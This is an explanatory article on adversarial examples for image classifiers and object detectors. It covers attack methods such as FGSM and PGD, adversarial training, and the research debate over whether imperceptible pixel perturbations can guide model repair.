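# Can adversarial examples without semantic meaning guide model repair?

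## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as repairing a model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has found or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known kind is a photograph with pixel values shifted by amounts too small to see but large enough to change the model's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of their illustrations, an image-recognition network labelled assorted photographs, all imperceptibly altered, as ostriches.

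An input that exposes a fault might also help to remove it. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They kept mixing new adversarial examples into the training data, and the error on new digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best ordinary method in their comparison. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the signals inside the network, and perturbing the higher layers seemed more useful than perturbing the input. Researchers still disagree about whether such inputs can guide a repair. Critics argue that developers cannot learn what to fix from a change nobody can describe.

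### Classifiers and object detectors

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

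An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image, names each object and gives each box a confidence score. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction is a true positive at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.75 it is a false positive and the object counts as missed.

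Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If a street scene holds ten cars and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them right, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

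$$\mathrm{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Here $p(r)$ is the best precision the detector reaches at recall $r$ or higher, the convention in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023). Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) describes it as the most common measure for detectors. Some papers compute mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 alone, while others average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) notes is a stricter standard. Two mAP figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same thresholds.

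A single average also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a detector makes. According to *LipSSD* (2026), attacks can suppress correct boxes, create false ones, change labels or increase computing time. If mAP falls by ten points, a developer cannot tell from that number whether the detector missed real pedestrians or detected ones that weren't there.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A pixel perturbation is a direct change to the pixel values, and a norm measures its size. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ entries, the $L_p$ norm is

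$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p=2$, this is the straight-line distance between the two images. The $L_\infty$ norm, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any one entry.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$ to an image $x$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

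The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. For a deep network the exact minimum is hard to find. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scanning, gives this as the reason why attackers often fix a bound instead. They choose a largest allowed size, epsilon ($\epsilon$), and look for the perturbation within it that does the most damage to the loss $L$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label:

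$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

The minimal attack measures the distance to the closest input that the model gets wrong, and the bounded attack measures how much the loss can rise within a given distance. The bounded attack can fail because the loss may rise while the model's answer stays correct, in which case the perturbed image is not an adversarial example.

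A common budget for images is $\epsilon=8/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets every value move by up to eight levels. *TrackFlood* (2026) uses this budget to attack a detector. The attack is meant to flood a tracking system with objects, and in the frame the paper shows, detections rise from 7 to 40.

Epsilon has to stay small, or the perturbation may change the correct answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. Even a small norm only approximates what people notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, acknowledges this limitation but defends the common norms as mathematically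 explicit. For example, shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can produce a change that has a large norm but that a viewer doesn't notice.

Two methods of solving the bounded problem recur throughout the literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss for the correct label. Next the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. The attacker then discards the magnitudes, keeps the signs, and moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

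$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
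3. Wherever a number now lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
4. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD with $\epsilon=8$ levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. One of their networks, trained to resist PGD, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

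### Why invisible changes can add up

A linear model shows how this is possible. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results into one score, and the sign of the score decides between two labels. Suppose the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. All the contributions then push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues put the total at $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of one brightness level,

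$$\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9$$

No pixel has changed visibly, but a score that starts at −2.95 ends at +2.95. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, the probability of the wrong label rises from 5% to 95%.

The size of this effect depends on the signs of the changes. If the same one-level changes have random signs, they mostly cancel. When every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01, the score then typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap in a real network. It still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes around a sixteenth the size of that noise.

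Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation is large enough to see, but people can still read the digits. The paper shows the perturbation and remarks that a human would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

It is less clear how far the linear account applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random directions, the opposite of what the account assumes. The arithmetic above shows that tiny changes can suffice in a model with many inputs, but not that deep networks fail for the same reason.

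### Training on the attack

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the bounded attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the worst version of each image that the attack can find. In practice, for each batch, the developer's program runs PGD on the images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The attack has to run again for each batch because each update changes which perturbations fool the model.

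Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained normally got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. So the attack supplied something that noise did not, even if nobody could say what it was. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors, reports that researchers generally regard adversarial training and its variants as the most effective defence against adversarial examples, though defending against an attack is narrower than repairing a model.

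### Diagnosis, correction and checking

Repair starts from a trained model that gets some inputs wrong. You, Mo and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025), define fixing as an attempt to make the model perform correctly on a given set of such inputs, either by adjusting the data and retraining or by correcting particular layers or neurons. Getting those inputs right is not enough by itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), set two conditions on the repaired model $f'$:

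$$V(f')\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(f')\ge \mathrm{Acc}(f)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}$$

$V$ measures how badly the model violates a required property, for example as the share of adversarial attacks that succeed. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest violation the developer will tolerate, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the most accuracy on clean data the developer will give up (it is unrelated to the attacker's $\epsilon$).

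Repairing a model involves diagnosing what is wrong, changing the model or its data to correct it, and checking whether the fix works on inputs that weren't used to make it and whether it has caused new faults.

An adversarial example may help with one of these tasks but not another. Adversarial training corrects a model with hardly any diagnosis, because the gradient adjusts the weights without anyone needing to know what the fault was. By contrast, a photograph of a cyclist at dusk whom the detector missed suggests several diagnoses (the light, the angle, too few cyclists in the training data), but retraining on that one picture may correct very little. Diagnosis can also mean either finding which parts of the model to adjust or finding what data to collect. Sun and colleagues locate the neurons that contribute most to the wrong answers so that an optimiser can adjust them, but a list of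 neurons does not tell a developer which photographs to collect.

Apparent repairs tend to fail under closer checking. The fall from 89.4% to 17.9% was measured against FGSM, the same attack that supplied the training examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large epsilon overfitted to them and showed no robustness to PGD, a failure that testing with FGSM alone would have missed.

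You et al. tested 16 fixing methods on image classifiers for five datasets. The methods fixed more than 5% of the faults without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. One method fixed 36.49% of faults and introduced new ones at a rate of 12.39%. HUDD, which groups failing images by the network's internal activity and retrains on similar images, was among the best at raising accuracy, but it made the models easier to attack with pixel perturbations in every setting tested. The models were mostly small classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to detectors. Still, the results make it hard to accept a repair just because it works on the examples that prompted it.

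### What "semantic" means

Authors use the word "semantic" loosely. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) applies it to any altered image that still represents the same object, however large the alteration. A standard classifier was 5.7% accurate on the paper's adversarial images, which were made by randomly shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 images. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) also requires that the changes may arise naturally in the model's intended application. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) changes named properties of a street scene, such as the weather or the colour and rotation of a car, and contrasts these changes with "pixel-perturbations".

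A usable definition of a semantic change needs two conditions: a person can name the change, and it is possible in the setting where the model is used. Turning a stop sign violet is easy to name, but a car is unlikely to encounter a violet stop sign. Fog meets both conditions for a car's camera but only the first for a hospital scanner. The FGSM pattern fails the first condition, because the only full description of it is a list of 150,528 plus and minus signs. It also fails the second unless an attacker can edit the image file, because a camera on a road will practically never produce that exact pattern by accident.

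Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), offer an exact way to state the difference. They treat robustness as a specification, a requirement that the model must meet on a defined set of inputs, and an input that breaks the requirement is a counterexample. The adversary must find an admissible input that is close enough to the original and produces a wrong enough output. A pixel attack admits any array of valid pixel values, while a semantic attack admits a narrower set or measures closeness by meaning instead of by pixels. An imperceptibly altered photograph is therefore a valid counterexample to the requirement that no change within epsilon may alter the answer, though a developer may still doubt that this was the requirement worth enforcing.

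## Why do critics say that pixel perturbations cannot show what to fix?

Two papers from 2018 make most of the case against pixel perturbations, one on engineering grounds and the other on security grounds. Dreossi and colleagues, writing about engineering, argue that the usual perturbations ignore the setting where a model will operate, and that developers should look first for changes that could arise there. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) report that nearly all the defence papers they surveyed assume the attacker receives a random image and may alter it by at most epsilon. They could not find a real system whose attackers would have to keep to those rules.

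They set aside research with other aims, such as better accuracy on new data, so their paper is not by itself an argument about repair. As a criticism of repair, the case comes down to four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Nobody can describe the change, so a developer cannot tell from it which pictures to collect. This claim would fail if someone could turn a set of perturbations into a description that predicts which new images the model will get wrong.
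- The change does not arise in use. Images from deployed cameras and records of real attacks would be the evidence to look at.
- A small norm does not guarantee unchanged meaning. To test this, researchers can show altered images to people and ask what they see.
- Removing the fault does not remove realistic errors. The test is to train one model on perturbations and another on the same amount of other extra data, then count the errors of both on realistic images that neither has seen.

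A developer can accept some of the critics' claims and reject others. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits after training on perturbations that nobody could describe. Researchers also dispute whether the perturbations are as meaningless as they look, because some may exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in real data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

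### Changes that no camera or attacker would make

The defence papers often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, and some people wear T-shirts printed with road signs, so the car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway.

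Other attackers have just as little use for invisible changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or an odd border. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so it has no original to resemble. Both attackers have content to preserve (the fight, the advertisement) but don't need to hide any changes. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case that required an undetectable change, although they acknowledged that one might be found.

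An attacker can also skip perturbations and submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences in their survey made this attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to other changes. They used a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that nobody had yet defeated within that limit. They could make it fail on every image by changing only the background, while leaving the digits readable. When they drew random lines across the digits, the median number of tries before an error was six. These results concern only one network on a very simple task, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations transfers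 to large ones that don't change the label.

### Which errors matter to the whole system

A model is usually one part of a larger system. Dreossi and colleagues argue that developers should look for the model's errors that make the whole system break its specification. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera feeds a neural network that looks for obstacles, and a controller decides when to brake. The specification requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle ahead at every moment $t$ of a drive of length $T$:

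$$\|x_{\mathrm{car}}(t)-x_{\mathrm{obs}}(t)\|_2\ge 2 \quad \text{for all } t\in[0,T]$$

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second and can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second. It needs 15 metres to stop, so it must start braking while the obstacle is at least 17 metres away. If the network misses the obstacle at 60 metres but finds it at 40, the car can still brake in time. If the network still misses it at 16 metres, the car breaks the specification.

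Dreossi and colleagues look for the errors that matter as follows:

1. Assume that the network is always right, and work out the set of situations $U^+$ in which the car meets the specification.
2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and work out the corresponding set $U^-$.
3. Take the situations that are in $U^+$ but not in $U^-$. These are the ones where the outcome can depend on the network.
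4. Within them, vary features of the scene and record the images that the network gets wrong.
5. Feed each error back into the model of the whole system, and check whether the car comes too close.

They applied this to Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, and varied another car's distance ahead, its sideways position, and the brightness of the picture. One of the misclassified images showed a car too far away to be a hazard. Another showed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road and near enough that failing to detect it could break the 2-metre rule. A developer can act on that error because it can be described by distance, sideways position and brightness, which people understand.

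In a later version of the paper, Dreossi and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel perturbations is unnecessary where the resulting errors cause no system failure, so developers with limited computing power can use it elsewhere.

However, under this argument, whether an error matters depends on its consequences, regardless of its cause. A pixel perturbation that hides an obstacle at 16 metres violates the specification, while fog that hides one at 200 metres does not. The argument therefore counts against pixel perturbations only when combined with the claim that they don't arise in use. It also requires a written specification and a way to simulate the system, which a photo-tagging service probably lacks. Finding a relevant error doesn't guarantee a repair either. In another simulation, after retraining on errors of this kind, the car still hit the obstacle, though at a lower speed.

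### Does any norm match what people notice?

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with a pixel norm. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had. Sen and colleagues then tested whether any such norm fits human perception.

Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture first looked different from the original. Each person did this with ten kinds of perturbation per photograph, including FGSM and PGD patterns, scattered dots and solid rectangles. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

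If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from it. For the panda, the median just-noticeable $L_1$ distance was 1,068,581 with the FGSM pattern and 8,928 with dots at 96 random pixels, about 120 times less. The $L_\infty$ norm also matched perception poorly. On the cat, people noticed a small rectangle at a median of 35 brightness levels and a large one at 12.

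Checking norms one at a time could never rule out every value of $p$, so Sen and colleagues also compared perturbations that change the same number of values, $s$, by the same amount, $a$. For these, every norm reduces to

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s}a^p\Big)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p}$$

If two perturbations both change 288 values, every pixel norm predicts that people will notice them at the same $a$. On the cat photograph, people noticed changes to 288 randomly placed red values at a median of 62 levels, but to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37. No choice of $p$ can explain the difference, because a norm does not depend on where in the picture a change falls. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same objection and adds that pixels along edges matter more to people than most other pixels.

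The $L_3$ norm fit the human data best, better than structural similarity (a common measure of image quality), but the fit was still loose.

The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could go back and compare each altered image with the original, which people inspecting images in practice often cannot do. It also measured whether people notice a change, not whether the change alters the correct answer. For example, a rectangle added to a photograph of a panda may be easy to see, but the correct label is still "panda". The results make epsilon a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, but they don't show that adversarial training uses wrong labels.

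Even perturbations at the common budget of 8/255 may be visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to pick out perturbed photographs of birds. The researchers first showed them an image at 8/255 as an example of a "highly perturbed" one.

### When a small change alters the correct answer

If a perturbation within epsilon turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, adversarial training teaches the model to keep calling it a 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an input an invariance adversarial example because the correct answer has changed but the model's answer has not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

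They define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that gives an image $x$ a different correct answer:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people would give, $y$ is the original label, and $\bot$ stands for an image that nobody can label. Where the norm does not match meaning, some changes larger than $\varepsilon^*$ do not alter the label people would give. Training with $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon^*$ may leave the model vulnerable to those changes. Training with $\varepsilon$ above $\varepsilon^*$ forces the model to ignore at least one change that does alter the label, so no value of $\varepsilon$ avoids both problems.

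A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. Under a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to images of other classes, so the developer could label any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image and would no longer need the model.

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers altered 100 handwritten digits with a program. For each, the program found the digit of another class that was most similar after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

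| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Robust models did worse than an ordinary one on digits whose label the perturbation had changed. With perturbations limited to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human labels on 33% of these digits, while a network trained on PGD examples with the same limit agreed on none.

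Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images where that label has become wrong.

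These limits are very large. A limit of 0.4 lets each pixel change by 102 of its 255 levels, compared with 8 in the usual tests on colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because researchers had not achieved robustness to such large changes on any other vision task. They report that training with a limit below 0.1 already made networks more prone to these errors than undefended ones, but 0.1 is still about 25 levels. The results on digits show that the conflict is real, but not how much it matters at 8/255.

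### A ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined that budget on CIFAR-10. Their best network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but only 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. To estimate how far more computing could raise the second figure, they trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas to the loss under attack. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the formula is

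$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains, so the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%.

A small human study suggested why. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the 10,000 in the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Some of these images clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

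Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The match is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any network the team trained, and the human figure comes from three people. By the study's numbers, those people also mislabelled more than one in ten of the unaltered originals, so the attack cannot account for all of their errors. Of the network's 2,629 errors, 1,902 were on images that still fitted their labels, and removing the invalid images raises its score only from 73.71% to 79.49%. At this budget, the mismatch between norm and meaning therefore explains roughly a quarter of a very robust network's failures, and the rest still look like faults in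 the network.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect. A lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, saw two images attacked within 8/255 and consistently picked the same wrong classes as the model from a short list. One of the attacks aimed to make a house look like a road. Because the demonstration used only two selected images and a short list of answers, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

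### Keeping the meaning intact during training

If some training images no longer fit their labels, a developer could restrain the attack that produces them. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) tried this in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*. They observed that attacks on ordinary networks look like noise, whereas attacks on adversarially trained networks often look like another class. In their CIFAR-10 examples, a perturbation size of 32/255 turned a ship into an aeroplane, and 16/255 produced an ambiguous mixture of the two. At 8/255 the labels still fit, but some pictures mixed two classes.

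Ordinary PGD looks only at the probability of the correct class, so it can succeed either by erasing the ship or by adding an aeroplane. Lee and colleagues changed the loss that the attack maximises:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_y-\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, $y$ is the correct class and $K$ is the number of classes. When $\alpha=0$, this is the ordinary loss. With a larger $\alpha$, the attack can also raise the loss by making the other classes less likely. Lee and colleagues argue that this steers the attack towards pixels that all classes share, and away from drawing an aeroplane.

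When Lee and colleagues added the method to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose only from 57.32% to 58.22%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.97% to 84.60%. In a separate experiment, the best $\alpha$ for accuracy under attack rose with the training budget, from 0 at 4/255 to 0.2 at 8/255 and 0.4 at 16/255. This pattern would make sense if larger budgets damage the meaning of more images. But a larger $\alpha$ also weakens the attack, which may simply make training easier. Lee and colleagues did not ask people to label the training images, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

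### The replies

Attackers don't have to produce natural images. Dreossi and colleagues accept this, and although they want to prioritize semantic changes, they think arbitrary changes are worth considering for security. Goodfellow, who helped invent FGSM and co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of that paper in a separate passage. He argues that for security, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. FGSM errors are easy to find and repeat, even though they make up a tiny share of all possible images.

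On this view, the right defence depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model justified its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a reasonable way to choose a defence for a service that accepts image files from strangers. It gives much less reason to use the same perturbations to diagnose the model behind a car's camera, because an attacker would first need access to the image data.

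Another reply is that the norm ball, the set of all images within a distance epsilon of an original, lets a program search for errors without human help. Most possible images have no label, and asking people for labels is slow. If the ball is small enough, a tester can reuse the original's label for every image inside it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solutions might carry over to harder problems, and that by 2018 the solutions did not seem to.

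A small enough ball does set a minimal requirement. If a model stops recognising a clear photograph of a bus because each pixel value has changed by one level, the fault is in the model. Choosing epsilon is difficult because the requirement is sound only while epsilon stays below $\varepsilon^*$. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, 8/255 seems too large for about 7% of CIFAR-10 images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. They propose removing such images from the benchmark. A developer could also choose a smaller epsilon.

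The violations that remain are real faults. Gilmer and colleagues themselves conclude that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". But a developer has to test a detector on pictures of fallen signs, or of cars on the wrong side of the road, to learn whether removing those errors also helps it in these cases.

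## Are pixel perturbations meaningless, or do they use patterns people cannot see?

People cannot describe a typical pixel perturbation, but it may still contain a real pattern that they cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on images whose labels matched only the perturbations. The network then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, and they concluded that perturbations can carry real information about the data. Other researchers have reproduced this result, but they have also made perturbations that carry almost no such information. The difference matters for repair because the two kinds of perturbation have different causes.

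### Learning from wrong labels

The experiment runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard set of labelled images, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every cat becomes a deer).
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that wrong class.
4. Relabel the image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
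5. Train a new network from scratch on this set, in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and with a version of the large photograph collection ImageNet that has only a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
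| Perturbed, wrong labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network scored much higher on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbation that pushed a cat towards "deer" must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of deer. If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the original network, the new network would have learned to rely on that quirk. Ordinary photographs don't contain it, so the new network would have done no better than guessing.

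With random labels, the network could still be learning from something visible. The original image's visible content doesn't predict its random label, so a perturbation that makes a cat look very slightly more like a deer could leave a faint but learnable trace. The fixed rule removes this possibility because every image labelled "deer" plainly shows a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would call test cats deer and score close to zero. The 43.7% score is therefore more convincing than the higher score with random labels.

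### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

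$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any $\gamma\ge 0$.

Suppose a program has to tell cats ($+1$) from dogs ($-1$) using two independent, normally distributed measurements. Ear shape averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint fur texture averages $+0.1$ for cats and $-0.1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measurement alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and after rescaling each is useful, with a correlation of $\rho=0.71$ with the label. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the correlation for ear shape falls only to 0.57, so ear shape is robust. The correlation for texture falls to $-0.71$, so texture now predicts the wrong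 animal 84% of the time.

A program that uses both measurements is right 92% of the time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the resulting program will use the texture too. On this account, the network is doing what it was trained to do, and the problem is that the training objective doesn't penalize reliance on fragile patterns.

The account also explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from that set.

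### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make perturbations without this shared content. He trained ten extra networks from different random starting weights and attacked the target network $f$ by minimising

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

where $t$ is the wrong class, $y$ the correct one and $f_i$ the extra networks. The attack has to push $f$ to the wrong class while the other ten keep giving the right answer. A pattern that all the networks had learned from the data would fool them too, so this rules it out.

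| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Normal-image accuracy after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is below chance because the network learned from the visible content instead. It gave 75.9% of normal test images the label that the fixed rule would assign, for example labeling cats as deer.

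Nakkiran's figures also limit the original finding, since they show that the invisible pattern can outweigh the visible one under some attacks but not others. Even with ordinary PGD at this budget, the new network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). When he limited the perturbation by the $L_2$ norm, the network gave the correct label more often (33.2% to 27.3%).

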